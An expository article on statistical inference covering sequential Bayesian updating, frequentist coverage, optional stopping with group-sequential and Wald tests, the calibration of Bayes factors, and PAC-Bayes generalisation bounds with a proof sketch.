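# Updating Prior Knowledge Step by Step in Bayesian and Frequentist Learning

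## What Bayesian updating and frequentist guarantees promise

Bayesian and frequentist statistics are the two main schools of statistical inference, the practice of drawing conclusions about an unknown quantity from data affected by chance. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the unknown quantity, and revises it as data come in. A frequentist judges a procedure by how often it would err over many repeated samples, whatever the true value is. In many routine problems, the two schools give nearly the same answers.

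Learning in steps means analysing a batch of data, keeping the result, and starting from it when the next batch arrives. Bayesian inference has a simple rule for this that loses no information, and frequentist theory has struggled to match it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* that, after two and a half decades of research in their branch of frequentist learning theory, a way to update priors in sequence without losing information about how far to trust them had "remained elusive".

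### Updating in batches

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of heads, θ. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution over the values of θ from 0 to 1, set before the first toss. Bayesian updating also needs the likelihood, p(x | θ), which is the probability of the observed data x given θ (the bar means "given"). With the data fixed, the likelihood shows how well each value of θ accounts for them. For example, the probability of seven heads in ten tosses is about 27% if θ is 0.7, but less than 0.001% if θ is 0.1.

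Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, and the result is the posterior, the distribution held after seeing the data:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and a constant scales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem follows from the multiplication rule of probability, so Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, did not treat it as an extra assumption. In his view, anyone who uses probability to describe uncertainty about both the parameter and the data has to update this way.

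Now let the data come in two batches, x₁ and x₂, that are independent once θ is fixed. The likelihood of both together is the product of their separate likelihoods, so

p(θ | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(x₂ | θ) p(x₁ | θ) p(θ) ∝ p(x₂ | θ) p(θ | x₁)

The factors p(x₁ | θ) p(θ) in the middle are, up to a constant, the posterior after the first batch. Someone who keeps only that posterior and discards x₁ therefore reaches the same answer as someone who keeps every toss. Lindley put this as "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior", and he thought the words prior and posterior unfortunate because each makes sense only relative to particular data. The order of the batches makes no difference. If the second batch depends on the first even when θ is known, as in a time series, the rule still works with p(x₂ | θ, x₁) in place of p(x₂ | θ), but the analyst must also keep whatever part of x₁ is needed to compute that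 likelihood.

A convenient family of priors for the coin is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1). The likelihood of h heads and t tails is proportional to θ^h (1−θ)^t, so multiplying the prior by it adds h and t to the exponents, and Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + h, b + t). If we start from the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), and get 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior is Beta(8, 4). If we then use that as the prior for 20 more tosses and get 12 heads, the posterior is Beta(20, 12), which has a mean of 0.625. Updating once on all 30 tosses, with 19 heads and 11 tails, gives the same posterior.

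The two Beta parameters record both the current estimate and how much data it rests on. With a flat starting prior, a + b − 2 is the number of tosses seen so far, here 30. Beta(8, 4) and Beta(80, 40) both have a mean of two thirds, but the first rests on 10 tosses and the second on 118. After the batch with 12 heads in 20, the first mean moves to 0.625, while the second moves only to 0.657. The sequential rule needs the whole posterior because a colleague given only the estimate "two thirds" couldn't tell which of these updates was right.

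### A probability for the parameter, or a promise about the method

Removing 2.5% of the probability from each end of the Beta(20, 12) posterior leaves a 95% credible interval from about 0.45 to 0.78. Given the prior, the model and these 30 tosses, θ lies inside this interval with probability 95%.

A 95% confidence interval is written the same way as a 95% credible interval but means something different. The 95% describes the procedure that turns any data set into an interval. Over repeated samples, 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true value. Lindley described confidence as a probability statement about the interval given θ, and a credible interval as a statement about θ given the data. He added that practitioners often confuse the two.

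Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004), in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, a note on setting limits in particle physics, stress that coverage is a property of the technique, not of any one interval, and that it can change with the true value, so it is a function, C(θ). The frequentist guarantee is that C(θ) is at least 95% for *every* θ the model allows, because the true value is unknown and a method that works for only some values may fail for that one. Frequentists accept coverage above 95%, which means longer intervals and weaker tests of theories, but regard coverage below it as a serious defect. The guarantee requires the model to be right, and Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, add that ordinary coverage refers to studies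 run to a fixed plan.

An interval can have the promised coverage and still be useless. Zhang (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, describes a method that ignores the data and randomly returns either every possible value or none. If it returns every value 95% of the time, its coverage is exactly 95%, whatever the true value is. Coverage guards against overclaiming, but it does not ensure that an interval is short. Good prior knowledge can shorten the interval, which is why a frequentist might want a prior.

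### Right on average, wrong for some truths

Credible intervals do keep a weaker version of the promise. Suppose that nature draws θ from the prior and then draws the data from the likelihood. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, give the short proof that a 95% credible interval then contains θ 95% of the time. Write A(x) for the interval computed from data x, and 1{θ ∈ A(x)} for a quantity that is 1 when θ is inside and 0 otherwise. Then

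∫ C(θ) p(θ) dθ = ∫∫ 1{θ ∈ A(x)} p(x | θ) p(θ) dx dθ = ∫ [ ∫ 1{θ ∈ A(x)} p(θ | x) dθ ] p(x) dx = 0.95

The middle step uses Bayes' theorem to rewrite p(x | θ) p(θ) as p(θ | x) p(x). The expression in square brackets is the posterior probability of the interval, which is 0.95 for every x by construction.

*Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) describes the average as taken over a large number of laboratories, each studying a different truth. If the truths come from the same distribution that the investigators use as their prior, 95% of the laboratories get an interval that contains their truth. Without that match, the 95% is not guaranteed. Heinrich and colleagues think the theorem is of academic rather than practical interest, especially with a flat prior, because very large parameter values then dominate the average while the physicist usually cares about small ones.

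A badly placed prior can greatly reduce a credible interval's coverage at a particular true value. Suppose an unknown mean θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single observation x is normally distributed around θ with variance 1. The posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so the 95% credible interval is x/2 ± 1.39. The prior pulls the estimate halfway from x to zero. If θ is 0, this pull helps, and the interval almost always contains θ. If θ is 4, a typical observation is near 4, so the interval is centred near 2 and ends at about 3.4. It contains θ only when x exceeds about 5.2.

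| True mean θ | Coverage of the 95% credible interval | Coverage of x ± 1.96 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.4% | 95% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 95% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 95% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 95% |

The last column shows the ordinary confidence interval, which doesn't use the prior. It is about 40% longer than the Bayesian interval and covers equally well everywhere. These results are consistent with the theorem about averages. Under the prior, a mean at least as far from zero as 4 has a probability of about 1 in 16,000, so very poor coverage there barely lowers the average. Harris and Breheny plot the same model at the 80% level and find the same pattern, with too much coverage where the prior is dense and too little where it is thin. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, set the true value to 5, drew two observations, and computed a region for the next one. The Bayesian region was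 shorter than a region built to have valid coverage, but its own coverage was no longer valid. A reader who saw only the two regions would probably have preferred the Bayesian one.

Coverage gets closer to the stated level with more data. In the example above with θ = 4, it rises to 78.5% with ten observations and 93.3% with a hundred, so ten times the data cuts the shortfall to about a tenth, from 16.5 percentage points to 1.7. This pattern matches a theorem by John Hartigan that Berger (2022) calls astonishing in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*. Under the theorem, for essentially any prior that leaves no value out, the coverage of an equal-tailed credible interval (one that cuts the same probability off each end) differs from the stated level by an error that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the sample size.

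But the theorem describes what happens at one fixed true value as the sample grows, while the frequentist guarantee must hold for every possible true value at a fixed sample size. In the normal example with a hundred observations, coverage is about 2% when the true mean is 40, and at any sample size a sufficiently extreme true mean makes coverage very low. The problem is worse when there are infinitely many unknowns. Wasserman considers estimating an entire distribution function with the Dirichlet process, the usual Bayesian prior for the task, and reports that the worst-case coverage of the posterior band is in general zero.

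### Whether every truth has to count

Some statisticians doubt that the worst case is the right test. Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, distinguish a textbook frequentist, who fixes one true value and imagines repeating the same experiment, from a practical one, who will use the procedure on a long series of different problems. Their example is again a coin, tossed 50 times, with a standard Bayesian interval for the probability of heads, θ, slightly modified for the cases of no heads and all heads. Coverage is 100% when θ is 0 or 1 and drops to 88.4% when θ is 0.049 or 0.951. The textbook frequentist must call this an 88.4% procedure. Because real problems will not all have θ at 0.049, the practical frequentist averages the coverage over nearby values and gets close to 95% everywhere. Heinrich and colleagues suggest something similar in a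 footnote, but report that most frequentists in their field do not accept it.

*Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2012), another reply to the article that Zhang discusses, gives a more radical answer. It argues that Bayesian regions make statements about parameters and were never claimed to have correct frequentist coverage. This is true by definition, but it is not a satisfying answer. Berger imagines a widely used program for computing Bayesian intervals that reports 90% confidence on average, while only 70% of its intervals contain the truth. Something is very wrong with such a program, whatever its makers say the number means. A likely cause, according to Berger, is that people tend to state prior beliefs that are too narrow.

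Averaging coverage over nearby true values works well for the coin, where the dips in coverage are narrow. It helps much less in the normal example, where coverage is poor everywhere beyond about 2 on either side. A practical frequentist could accept that only by knowing that true values in that region are rare, which is an assumption built into the prior that might be wrong. Requiring good coverage at every true value is strict because it doesn't rely on that knowledge.

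### The posterior as the next prior

Bayes' theorem lets each posterior serve as the next prior, but it offers no guarantee that holds whatever the truth is. Confidence statements offer that guarantee but, as Lindley objected, do not combine by the rules of probability, so there is no equally simple way to feed one into the next. One possible way to get both is to let the prior affect how tight a conclusion is but never whether it is valid, so that a bad prior only reduces precision. PAC-Bayes, the theory that Wu and colleagues work in, does this for bounds on the error of a learned predictor. Using such guarantees sequentially creates difficulties in three places.

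The first is repeated looks at the data. A guarantee calculated for a fixed sample size no longer applies when an analyst checks the data as they arrive and stops at a pleasing result. In Patra and Jha's simulation, 100 unadjusted looks raised the false positive rate from the intended 5% to 37.6%.

The second is a prior that depends on the data used to compute the bound. PAC-Bayes bounds are lower when the posterior is close to the prior, but they require the prior to be independent of those data. If the same data shaped the prior, this reduction is unjustified and the bound may be too low.

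The third is a prior whose sample size is forgotten. The usual bounds count only the data that come after the prior, so a prior trained on a handful of points is treated the same as one trained on thousands. Each time the prior is replaced, more of the evidence is lost. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this a "leaky processing pipeline".

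## Decide whether early looks at the data break the conclusion

Suppose a trial compares two equally good treatments. The null hypothesis is that they do not differ, so rejecting it would be a type I error, or false positive. A standard test computes a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, and rejects the hypothesis when p is below 5%. If the researchers test once, at a sample size they fixed beforehand, they make this error 5% of the time.

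Optional stopping means deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the data so far. If researchers test after every fifty patients and stop as soon as p drops below 5%, they reject the null hypothesis whenever any of the tests is significant. Their false positive rate is therefore above 5%, and it rises with every look.

### How the error grows

Two 5% tests on separate data would give at least one false rejection 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. A second look at a growing data set raises the error rate less because it reuses the old data. The usual test statistic, z, is the observed difference divided by its standard error, and a 5% test rejects when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the null hypothesis is true, the correlation between z after i equal batches and z after j batches, with i smaller than j, is √(i/j). For one look halfway through and another at the end, the correlation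 is 0.71, which lowers the error rate from 9.75% to 8.3%.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated such rates in 1969 for binomial, normal and exponential data. The middle column below gives the rates for normal data and equally spaced looks. The last column gives what the rates would be if each look used entirely new data.

| Number of looks at the 5% level | Chance of a false rejection | The same, if the looks were independent |
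| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% |

Pocock (1978) prints the same rates in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. Patra and Jha simulated 100 looks and got 37.6%, which is consistent with those rates. D. Zhang's lecture notes, *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, list 27.4% for 100 looks. This must be a misprint for 37.4%, since the notes list 32.0% for 50 looks and extra looks cannot lower the rate.

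With no limit on the number of looks, a false rejection is certain. Suppose the researchers look at 100 observations, then at 10,000, then at a million, and so on. The old data make up only 1% of each new total, so the correlation between neighbouring looks is 0.1, and each look has a nearly independent 5% chance of error. If the looks continue forever, one of them will produce a false rejection, and extra looks in between can only make it happen sooner. But each nearly independent look requires many times more data than the last, so the error rate climbs slowly. Going from 100 looks to 1,000 raises it only from 37% to 53%.

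Websites that compare two versions of a page on live traffic can easily collect enough data for early looks to matter. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated a fairly cautious user who stops a test only when p is below 5% and the sample is as large as a sample-size calculator requires for the effect observed so far. After 10,000 observations, this user's error rate was still more than twice the intended rate.

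### Rules that allow early stopping

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the analyst check the data after every observation. It compares two specific values of an unknown quantity, such as a coin's probability of heads being 0.5, the null hypothesis, or 0.7. The analyst keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the tosses so far under 0.7 divided by their probability under 0.5. Each head multiplies the ratio by 1.4 and each tail by 0.6. The analyst rejects 0.5 if the ratio reaches 20, accepts 0.5 if it falls to 0.2, and otherwise tosses again. The analyst would reject 0.5 if the first nine tosses were all heads and accept it if the first four were all tails.

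The thresholds limit the error rates, however many looks there are. Any sequence of tosses that ends with a ratio of 20 or more is at least 20 times as probable under 0.7 as under 0.5. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1 under 0.7, so they add up to at most 1/20 under 0.5. The type I error rate is therefore at most 5%. By the same argument, the chance of accepting 0.5 when the truth is 0.7 is at most 20%.

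The analyst has to fix the two rival values, the probability model and the two thresholds in advance, but not the sample size. Manufacturers used the test for quality control in the Second World War, but it never became common in medicine. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this was because a trial might never end if the true effect lies between the two rival values. In the coin example, the ratio will eventually leave the band between 0.2 and 20 with probability 1, but nobody can say beforehand how many tosses that will take. This is a problem for a hospital, which needs a budget and an end date.

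Group-sequential designs do have an end date. The researchers plan a maximum sample size and a few interim analyses, and use a stricter threshold at each so that the total type I error is 5%. Klim McPherson showed doctors the idea in a two-page note in 1974. As Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount, the note gave a threshold of 1.07% for a trial with ten looks. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look, while the design of Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming is very strict early on and close to an ordinary test at the end. D. Zhang's notes give the thresholds for five looks:

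| Look | Reject if p is below (Pocock) | Reject if p is below (O'Brien–Fleming) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| Second | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| Third | 1.58% | 0.84% |
| Fourth | 1.58% | 2.25% |
| Fifth | 1.58% | 4.13% |

To have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the planned size, a trial using Pocock's design may need up to 21% more patients than a trial with one test. But it often stops early, so it needs 32% fewer patients on average when that effect is real. For O'Brien–Fleming, the maximum is 3% more and the average is 25% fewer. According to D. Zhang, researchers prefer conservative designs like O'Brien–Fleming for most monitored trials, partly because early data are less reliable and partly to avoid the awkward result of ending a trial with p = 0.03 and having to report no significant difference, as Pocock's rule requires.

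A threshold computed for five looks is right only if there are five looks. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) notes that experimenters who use one common threshold have to commit to the number of times they will peek. Error spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, relaxes this requirement by treating the 5% false positive rate as a budget. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares it to $5 in a bank account. A trial might spend $1 at each of three interim analyses and $2 at the end. The first look then rejects the null hypothesis at p below 1%. The second look's threshold is set so that, under the null hypothesis, the chance of not rejecting at the first look but rejecting at the second is another 1%, and so on.

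With error spending, the researchers fix the total error, the maximum amount of data and a function that sets how much of that error they may have used by each stage. They can then move or add a look, as long as they don't base its timing on the results. But they cannot reach the planned end with p = 0.06 and then recruit another hundred patients, because they have already used all the allowed error. E-processes, covered later, allow even this.

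### Whether Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule

A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior and sees seven heads in ten tosses gets a Beta(8, 4) posterior, whether the experimenter planned ten tosses or stopped because the results looked good. The decision to stop depends only on the tosses already seen, so it doesn't change how the likelihood varies with θ, the probability of heads. Lindley concluded in 1957 that the stopping rule is irrelevant to a Bayesian significance test.

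Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, checked this with simulations for an audience of psychologists, and de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, repeated and extended them. The test uses a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis divided by their probability under the null. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the Bayes factor equals the posterior odds, the odds on the alternative after seeing the data. Here the observations are normal with variance 1. Under the null hypothesis, their mean is 0. Under the alternative, the mean is unknown and has a standard normal prior. After n observations with sample mean x̄, the posterior odds are

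exp( n²x̄² / (2(n + 1)) ) / √(n + 1)

De Heide and Grünwald simulated 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis, drawing a new true mean from the prior for each experiment under the alternative. With optional stopping, each experiment continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or there were 25 observations. They then grouped the experiments by their final odds and counted how many in each group came from each hypothesis. If the odds are accurate, the group with final odds of 10 to 1 for the alternative should contain ten times as many experiments from the alternative as from the null. Posterior odds that pass this check are *calibrated*, and the simulated odds passed it both with a fixed sample of ten and with optional stopping.

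Rouder's simpler version sets the alternative mean to exactly 0.4. Among experiments with ten observations and odds of about 3.5 to 1 for the null, 3,072 came from the null and 858 from the alternative, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. With optional stopping, about 58% of the runs reached 10 to 1 and the odds clustered at the stopping thresholds, but the ratios still matched the odds. Rouder also let experiments run until p fell below 5% or there were 25 observations. The type I error rate of the p-value test rose to 11.5%, while the posterior odds computed from the same data stayed calibrated. The false rejections mostly had odds of only about 2.5 to 1 for an effect.

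This result must follow from the definition of the Bayes factor. Every data set with posterior odds of 10 is ten times as probable under the alternative as under the null, so any collection of such data sets is too. A stopping rule only determines which of them are in the collection. But the probability under the alternative is averaged over the prior, so the argument applies only if true effects occur with the frequencies given by the prior.

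### Calibration at a fixed truth

De Heide and Grünwald therefore ran the check again with one fixed effect, a fertilizer that raises the average length of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. They used the default Bayesian t test, which is common in psychology. Its prior on the effect size is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. Calibration was slightly off at a fixed sample size and far off with optional stopping. In experiments that stopped early, the reported odds were on average much higher than the true ones. Other fixed effects gave similar results.

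Rouder's normal example shows why. For a fixed true mean δ, the actual odds among experiments that stopped at n observations with the same |x̄| are exp(−nδ²/2) × cosh(nδx̄), where cosh(y) is the average of e^y and e^−y. The table uses δ = 0.3 and experiments that report odds of exactly 10 to 1.

| Observations at stopping | Sample mean that gives reported odds of 10 to 1 | Actual odds if the true mean is 0.3 |
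| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | ±2.07 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5 | ±1.24 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 10 | ±0.88 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 25 | ±0.57 | 11.8 to 1 |

A sample mean of 2 after two observations would be strong evidence if effects of that size were common, as the prior assumes. If the true mean were 2, the actual odds in the first row would be 36 to 1. When the true mean is 0.3, such a result is mostly luck and almost as likely with no effect. In every row, averaging over the prior gives exactly 10 to 1. Optional stopping includes experiments from the top rows, where a few early observations happened to be extreme, so the answer depends more on the prior than it would at a fixed sample size of 10 or 25.

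How much this matters depends on what the prior is. De Heide and Grünwald sort default priors, the ready-made ones that statistical software supplies, into three types:

| Type | What it is | Example | Under optional stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A special prior on a parameter that both hypotheses share | The prior 1/σ on the standard deviation σ in the t test | Calibrated whatever the true value of that parameter |
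| I | Any other prior that does not depend on the data or the design | The Cauchy prior on the effect size | Calibrated on average over the prior, but not at a fixed effect |
| II | A prior that depends on the sample size, the design or the stopping rule | The standard "g-prior" in regression | Calibration over the prior is not even defined |

Their 2018 draft, *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, has four types, so its numbers do not match these.

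Type 0 priors never exist for the effect being tested, so they cannot solve the problem alone. Type II priors are a problem in practice because, for example, the g-prior in a regression of growth on fertilizer dose changes with the doses used so far. A researcher who planned 40 pots and considers stopping at 23 has one prior for the planned design and another for the actual one, and no clear reason to prefer either.

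### The Bayesian replies

Rouder had already rejected testing at a fixed truth in a reply to Sanborn and Hills (2014), who showed in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* that a stopping rule can greatly raise an experimenter's chance of getting the evidence he or she wants. Rouder replied that this judges Bayesian statistics by a frequentist standard. An analyst has the data but does not know the truth, so the odds should be judged by whether they are right given the data.

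In a discussion of Gelman's *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis*, one commenter argues that if the true effect is zero, the most accurate procedure is to run no experiment and announce that there is no effect. Good performance under one assumed truth is therefore little evidence that a procedure is good. This is a fair objection to comparisons that consider only the null hypothesis, but it doesn't apply to a guarantee that must hold whatever the true effect is, because announcing no effect without an experiment is wrong whenever there is one.

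Rouder's argument works for someone who really believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald accept that, but doubt that many users of default priors believe them. If corn normally grows to 2 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the t test's Cauchy prior gives a new fertilizer a better than 1 in 20 chance of adding 6 metres or more. Jeffreys' prior, a common default for a coin, makes a probability of heads within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as likely as one between 0.49 and 0.51. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would bet at those odds, and most said no. Some defenders of default priors answer that these differ little from plausible subjective priors. That may be true at a fixed sample size, but the wheat example suggests that it is less safe to rely on when the decision to stop depends on the data.

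Gelman also thinks a Bayesian can legitimately stop on a good result, but adds that, whatever the prior for the effect, the model has to allow for drift if the effect may change over time. Otherwise, if the experiment stops on a good day, the analysis will treat that day as typical.

### What newer simulations add

*Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent simulations. The simulated trials had up to 500 observations and declared a treatment effective once the posterior probability of a positive effect exceeded 95%. With a nearly flat prior and no true effect, they wrongly declared the treatment effective 5% of the time with one look, 17% with ten and 40% with 500, the same rates as a one-sided p-value test. A sceptical prior, concentrated near zero, kept the rate at 4% even with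 500 looks, but lowered the chance of detecting a modest real effect from 93% to 70%.

They then drew the true effects from a prior and measured how often a declaration of effectiveness was correct. When the analysis used that same prior, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the odds that a declaration was correct were 332 to 1 with one look and 22 to 1 with 500. Massonnaud and colleagues take this fall as evidence that Bayesian trials are no less affected by repeated looks than frequentist ones. That seems too strong, because a posterior probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and the odds with 500 looks were still above that. The odds fall because a trial with one look often ends with a posterior probability far above 95%, while a trial with constant looks stops as soon as it passes 95%.

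The promise fails when the priors differ. Suppose the investigators use the nearly flat prior while true effects are small, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The odds that a declaration is correct are then 19 to 1 with one look, but only 2.8 to 1 with a hundred. Investigators might choose the flat prior to seem neutral, but it does worst here.

With default t tests, the main danger is missing small effects. *Is Optional Stopping Really No Problem for Bayesians?*, presented at a conference in 2025 by Göppert, Szillat and colleagues, reports simulations of experiments that stopped once the Bayes factor reached 3 or 1/3. When the true effect was small, the error rates were considerably higher than these thresholds suggest. A follow-up by Szillat, Göppert and colleagues, *Does Optional Stopping Lead to Higher Error Rates than Fixed-N Designs*, compared optional stopping with three ways of fixing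 the sample size. When effects were larger, all three missed fewer of them than optional stopping did. When effects were very small, optional stopping did better than the design whose fixed sample size was chosen to maximize findings of an effect.

Stricter stopping thresholds reduce the errors that early looks can cause. De Heide and Grünwald discuss a 2017 study by Schönbrodt and colleagues in which experimenters took at least 20 observations, then stopped when the odds reached 7 to 1 either way. They missed fewer than 4% of effects of size 0.3 or more, and needed smaller samples on average than with a standard t test. The University of Marburg's *Publication in Psychological Methods* (2022) describes a "Waldian t test", which keeps the Bayesian prior on the effect size but uses Wald's stopping thresholds, so that the actual error rates don't exceed the chosen ones.

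Some Bayes factors also control the type I error without simulation. If the null hypothesis is a single distribution, Wald's argument about sequences applies unchanged with the prior-averaged alternative in place of 0.7. Rejecting only when the Bayes factor reaches 20 keeps the type I error at or below 5% at any stopping time. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which the theory of e-processes builds on. The default t test has the same protection because its prior on σ is of type 0. De Heide and Grünwald warn that other default tests lack it, including a popular one for comparing two proportions.

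### Choosing which kind of safety to require

"Safe under optional stopping" can mean that the posterior is right for someone who believes the prior, that it is roughly right for particular values of the true effect, or that the rate of false rejections stays below a fixed limit. These steps help decide which of these guarantees an analysis needs.

1. Ask who will rely on the result. If it is only the analyst, and he or she would bet at the odds the prior implies, calibration over the prior is enough. The model should still allow for changes over time.
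2. If the prior is a default, or readers may hold different ones, simulate the actual stopping rule at several fixed effects, including small ones, and compare the reported odds with the true ones. If they differ too much, set a minimum sample size or use a more sceptical prior, and repeat the check.
3. If the prior depends on the sample size or the design, fix the design and do not stop early, or choose another prior.
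4. If a regulator, a journal or a company needs a limit on false positives, use a method that guarantees one. A group-sequential design suits a study with a known maximum size. Wald's test suits a choice between two specific values when the sample size can stay open. If neither the maximum size nor the schedule of looks is known, use an e-process, or a Bayes factor with a proven type I error limit.

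## Build a prior from data and bound the error of what is learned

A clinical trial usually tests one hypothesis, whereas machine learning selects a prediction rule from a large set, such as one spam filter out of all those a program could learn. The useful guarantee is therefore a limit on how often the selected rule will be wrong on new cases. PAC-Bayes provides such a limit, and prior knowledge can make it tighter.

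The *expected loss* of a rule h, L(h), is the probability that it errs on a new case. Its *empirical loss*, L̂(h), is the share of the n observed cases that it gets wrong. For a rule chosen before seeing the data, L̂(h) is an unbiased estimate of L(h). But a learner picks a rule because its empirical loss is low, and it may be low partly by luck. If 1,000 rules guess independently at random on ten yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is 62%. A valid bound on the expected loss of the chosen rule has to account for this selection.

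### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997 and David McAllester in 1998 started PAC-Bayesian theory to give, as Wu and colleagues put it, frequentist guarantees for Bayesian-style prediction rules. The learner starts with a prior π, a distribution over the rules that does not depend on the data. After seeing the data, the learner chooses a posterior ρ, which may be any distribution over the rules. For each new case, the resulting randomized predictor draws a rule from ρ and applies it. Its expected loss is E_ρ[L(h)], the average of L(h) over rules drawn from ρ.

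The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[ ln( ρ(h) / π(h) ) ]

If ρ puts all its mass on one rule h, KL(ρ‖π) equals ln(1/π(h)), which is 6.9 for a rule with prior mass 1/1000. If ten such rules fit the data equally well, spreading ρ evenly over them lowers the divergence to ln(100), or 4.6. The divergence is therefore smaller when the learner does not choose between rules that the data cannot tell apart. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* compares this to a restaurant where customers pay on leaving for the dishes they took. Older bounds, which depend on the size of the whole set of rules, are more like a buffet with a fixed price at the door.

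Seeger proved the classical bound in 2002, and Maurer tightened it in 2004. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

kl( E_ρ[L̂(h)] ‖ E_ρ[L(h)] ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

The lower-case kl is the KL divergence between two coins, one with probability q of heads and the other with probability p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The upper limit on the expected loss is the largest p that satisfies the inequality when q is the empirical loss. This limit rises with the KL divergence and with the confidence level 1 − δ, and falls as n grows. In a weaker version that is easier to read, the expected loss is at most the empirical loss plus the square root of half the right-hand side. The kl version is much tighter when the empirical loss is near zero, because the gap between the limit and the empirical loss then shrinks like 1/n instead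 of 1/√n.

Because the bound holds for all posteriors at once, the learner may search for the one that makes it smallest. For a common relaxation of the bound, the best posterior has the form

ρ(h) ∝ π(h) e^(−λ n L̂(h))

where λ sets how strongly the data count against the prior. If the loss were the negative logarithm of the likelihood and λ were 1, this would be Bayes' theorem. The guarantee doesn't need that form, though, and a bad prior only loosens the bound, by making the KL term large.

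The randomization is a restriction. When the rules form a continuum, as with the weights of a neural network, a posterior concentrated on a single rule usually has an infinite KL divergence from the prior. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) gives the example of a learner that outputs the sample mean, for which no prior yields a finite bound. Researchers therefore usually centre a normal distribution on the trained weights and bound the loss of networks drawn from it. A majority vote weighted by ρ avoids the random draws, but its guaranteed error can be twice as high, because whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the weight is on rules that are wrong. Even so, *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) lists PAC-Bayes among the few approaches whose bounds for neural networks are computable and nontrivial.

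### Why the bound holds

The proof rests on an inequality called change of measure. For any function f of the rule,

E_ρ[f(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^f(h)]

This holds because f(h) is the sum of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) and ln(e^f(h) π(h)/ρ(h)). The average of the first term over ρ is the KL divergence. The average of the second is at most ln E_π[e^f(h)], because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and averaging e^f(h) π(h)/ρ(h) over ρ gives E_π[e^f(h)].

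Now let f(h) = n kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)), which is large when a rule's empirical loss is far from its true loss. Because kl is convex, n times the left-hand side of the PAC-Bayes bound is at most E_ρ[f(h)], so we only need to bound E_π[e^{f(h)}]. This random quantity depends on the sample but not on ρ, so the result holds for all posteriors simultaneously.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. We apply this to E_π[e^f(h)], the average of e^f(h) over rules drawn from π, so we need to bound its average over samples. Since π is the same for every sample, we can average over samples first, one rule at a time. For any fixed rule, this average is at most 2√n. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, E_π[e^f(h)] is at most 2√n/δ, and taking the logarithm gives the last term of the bound.

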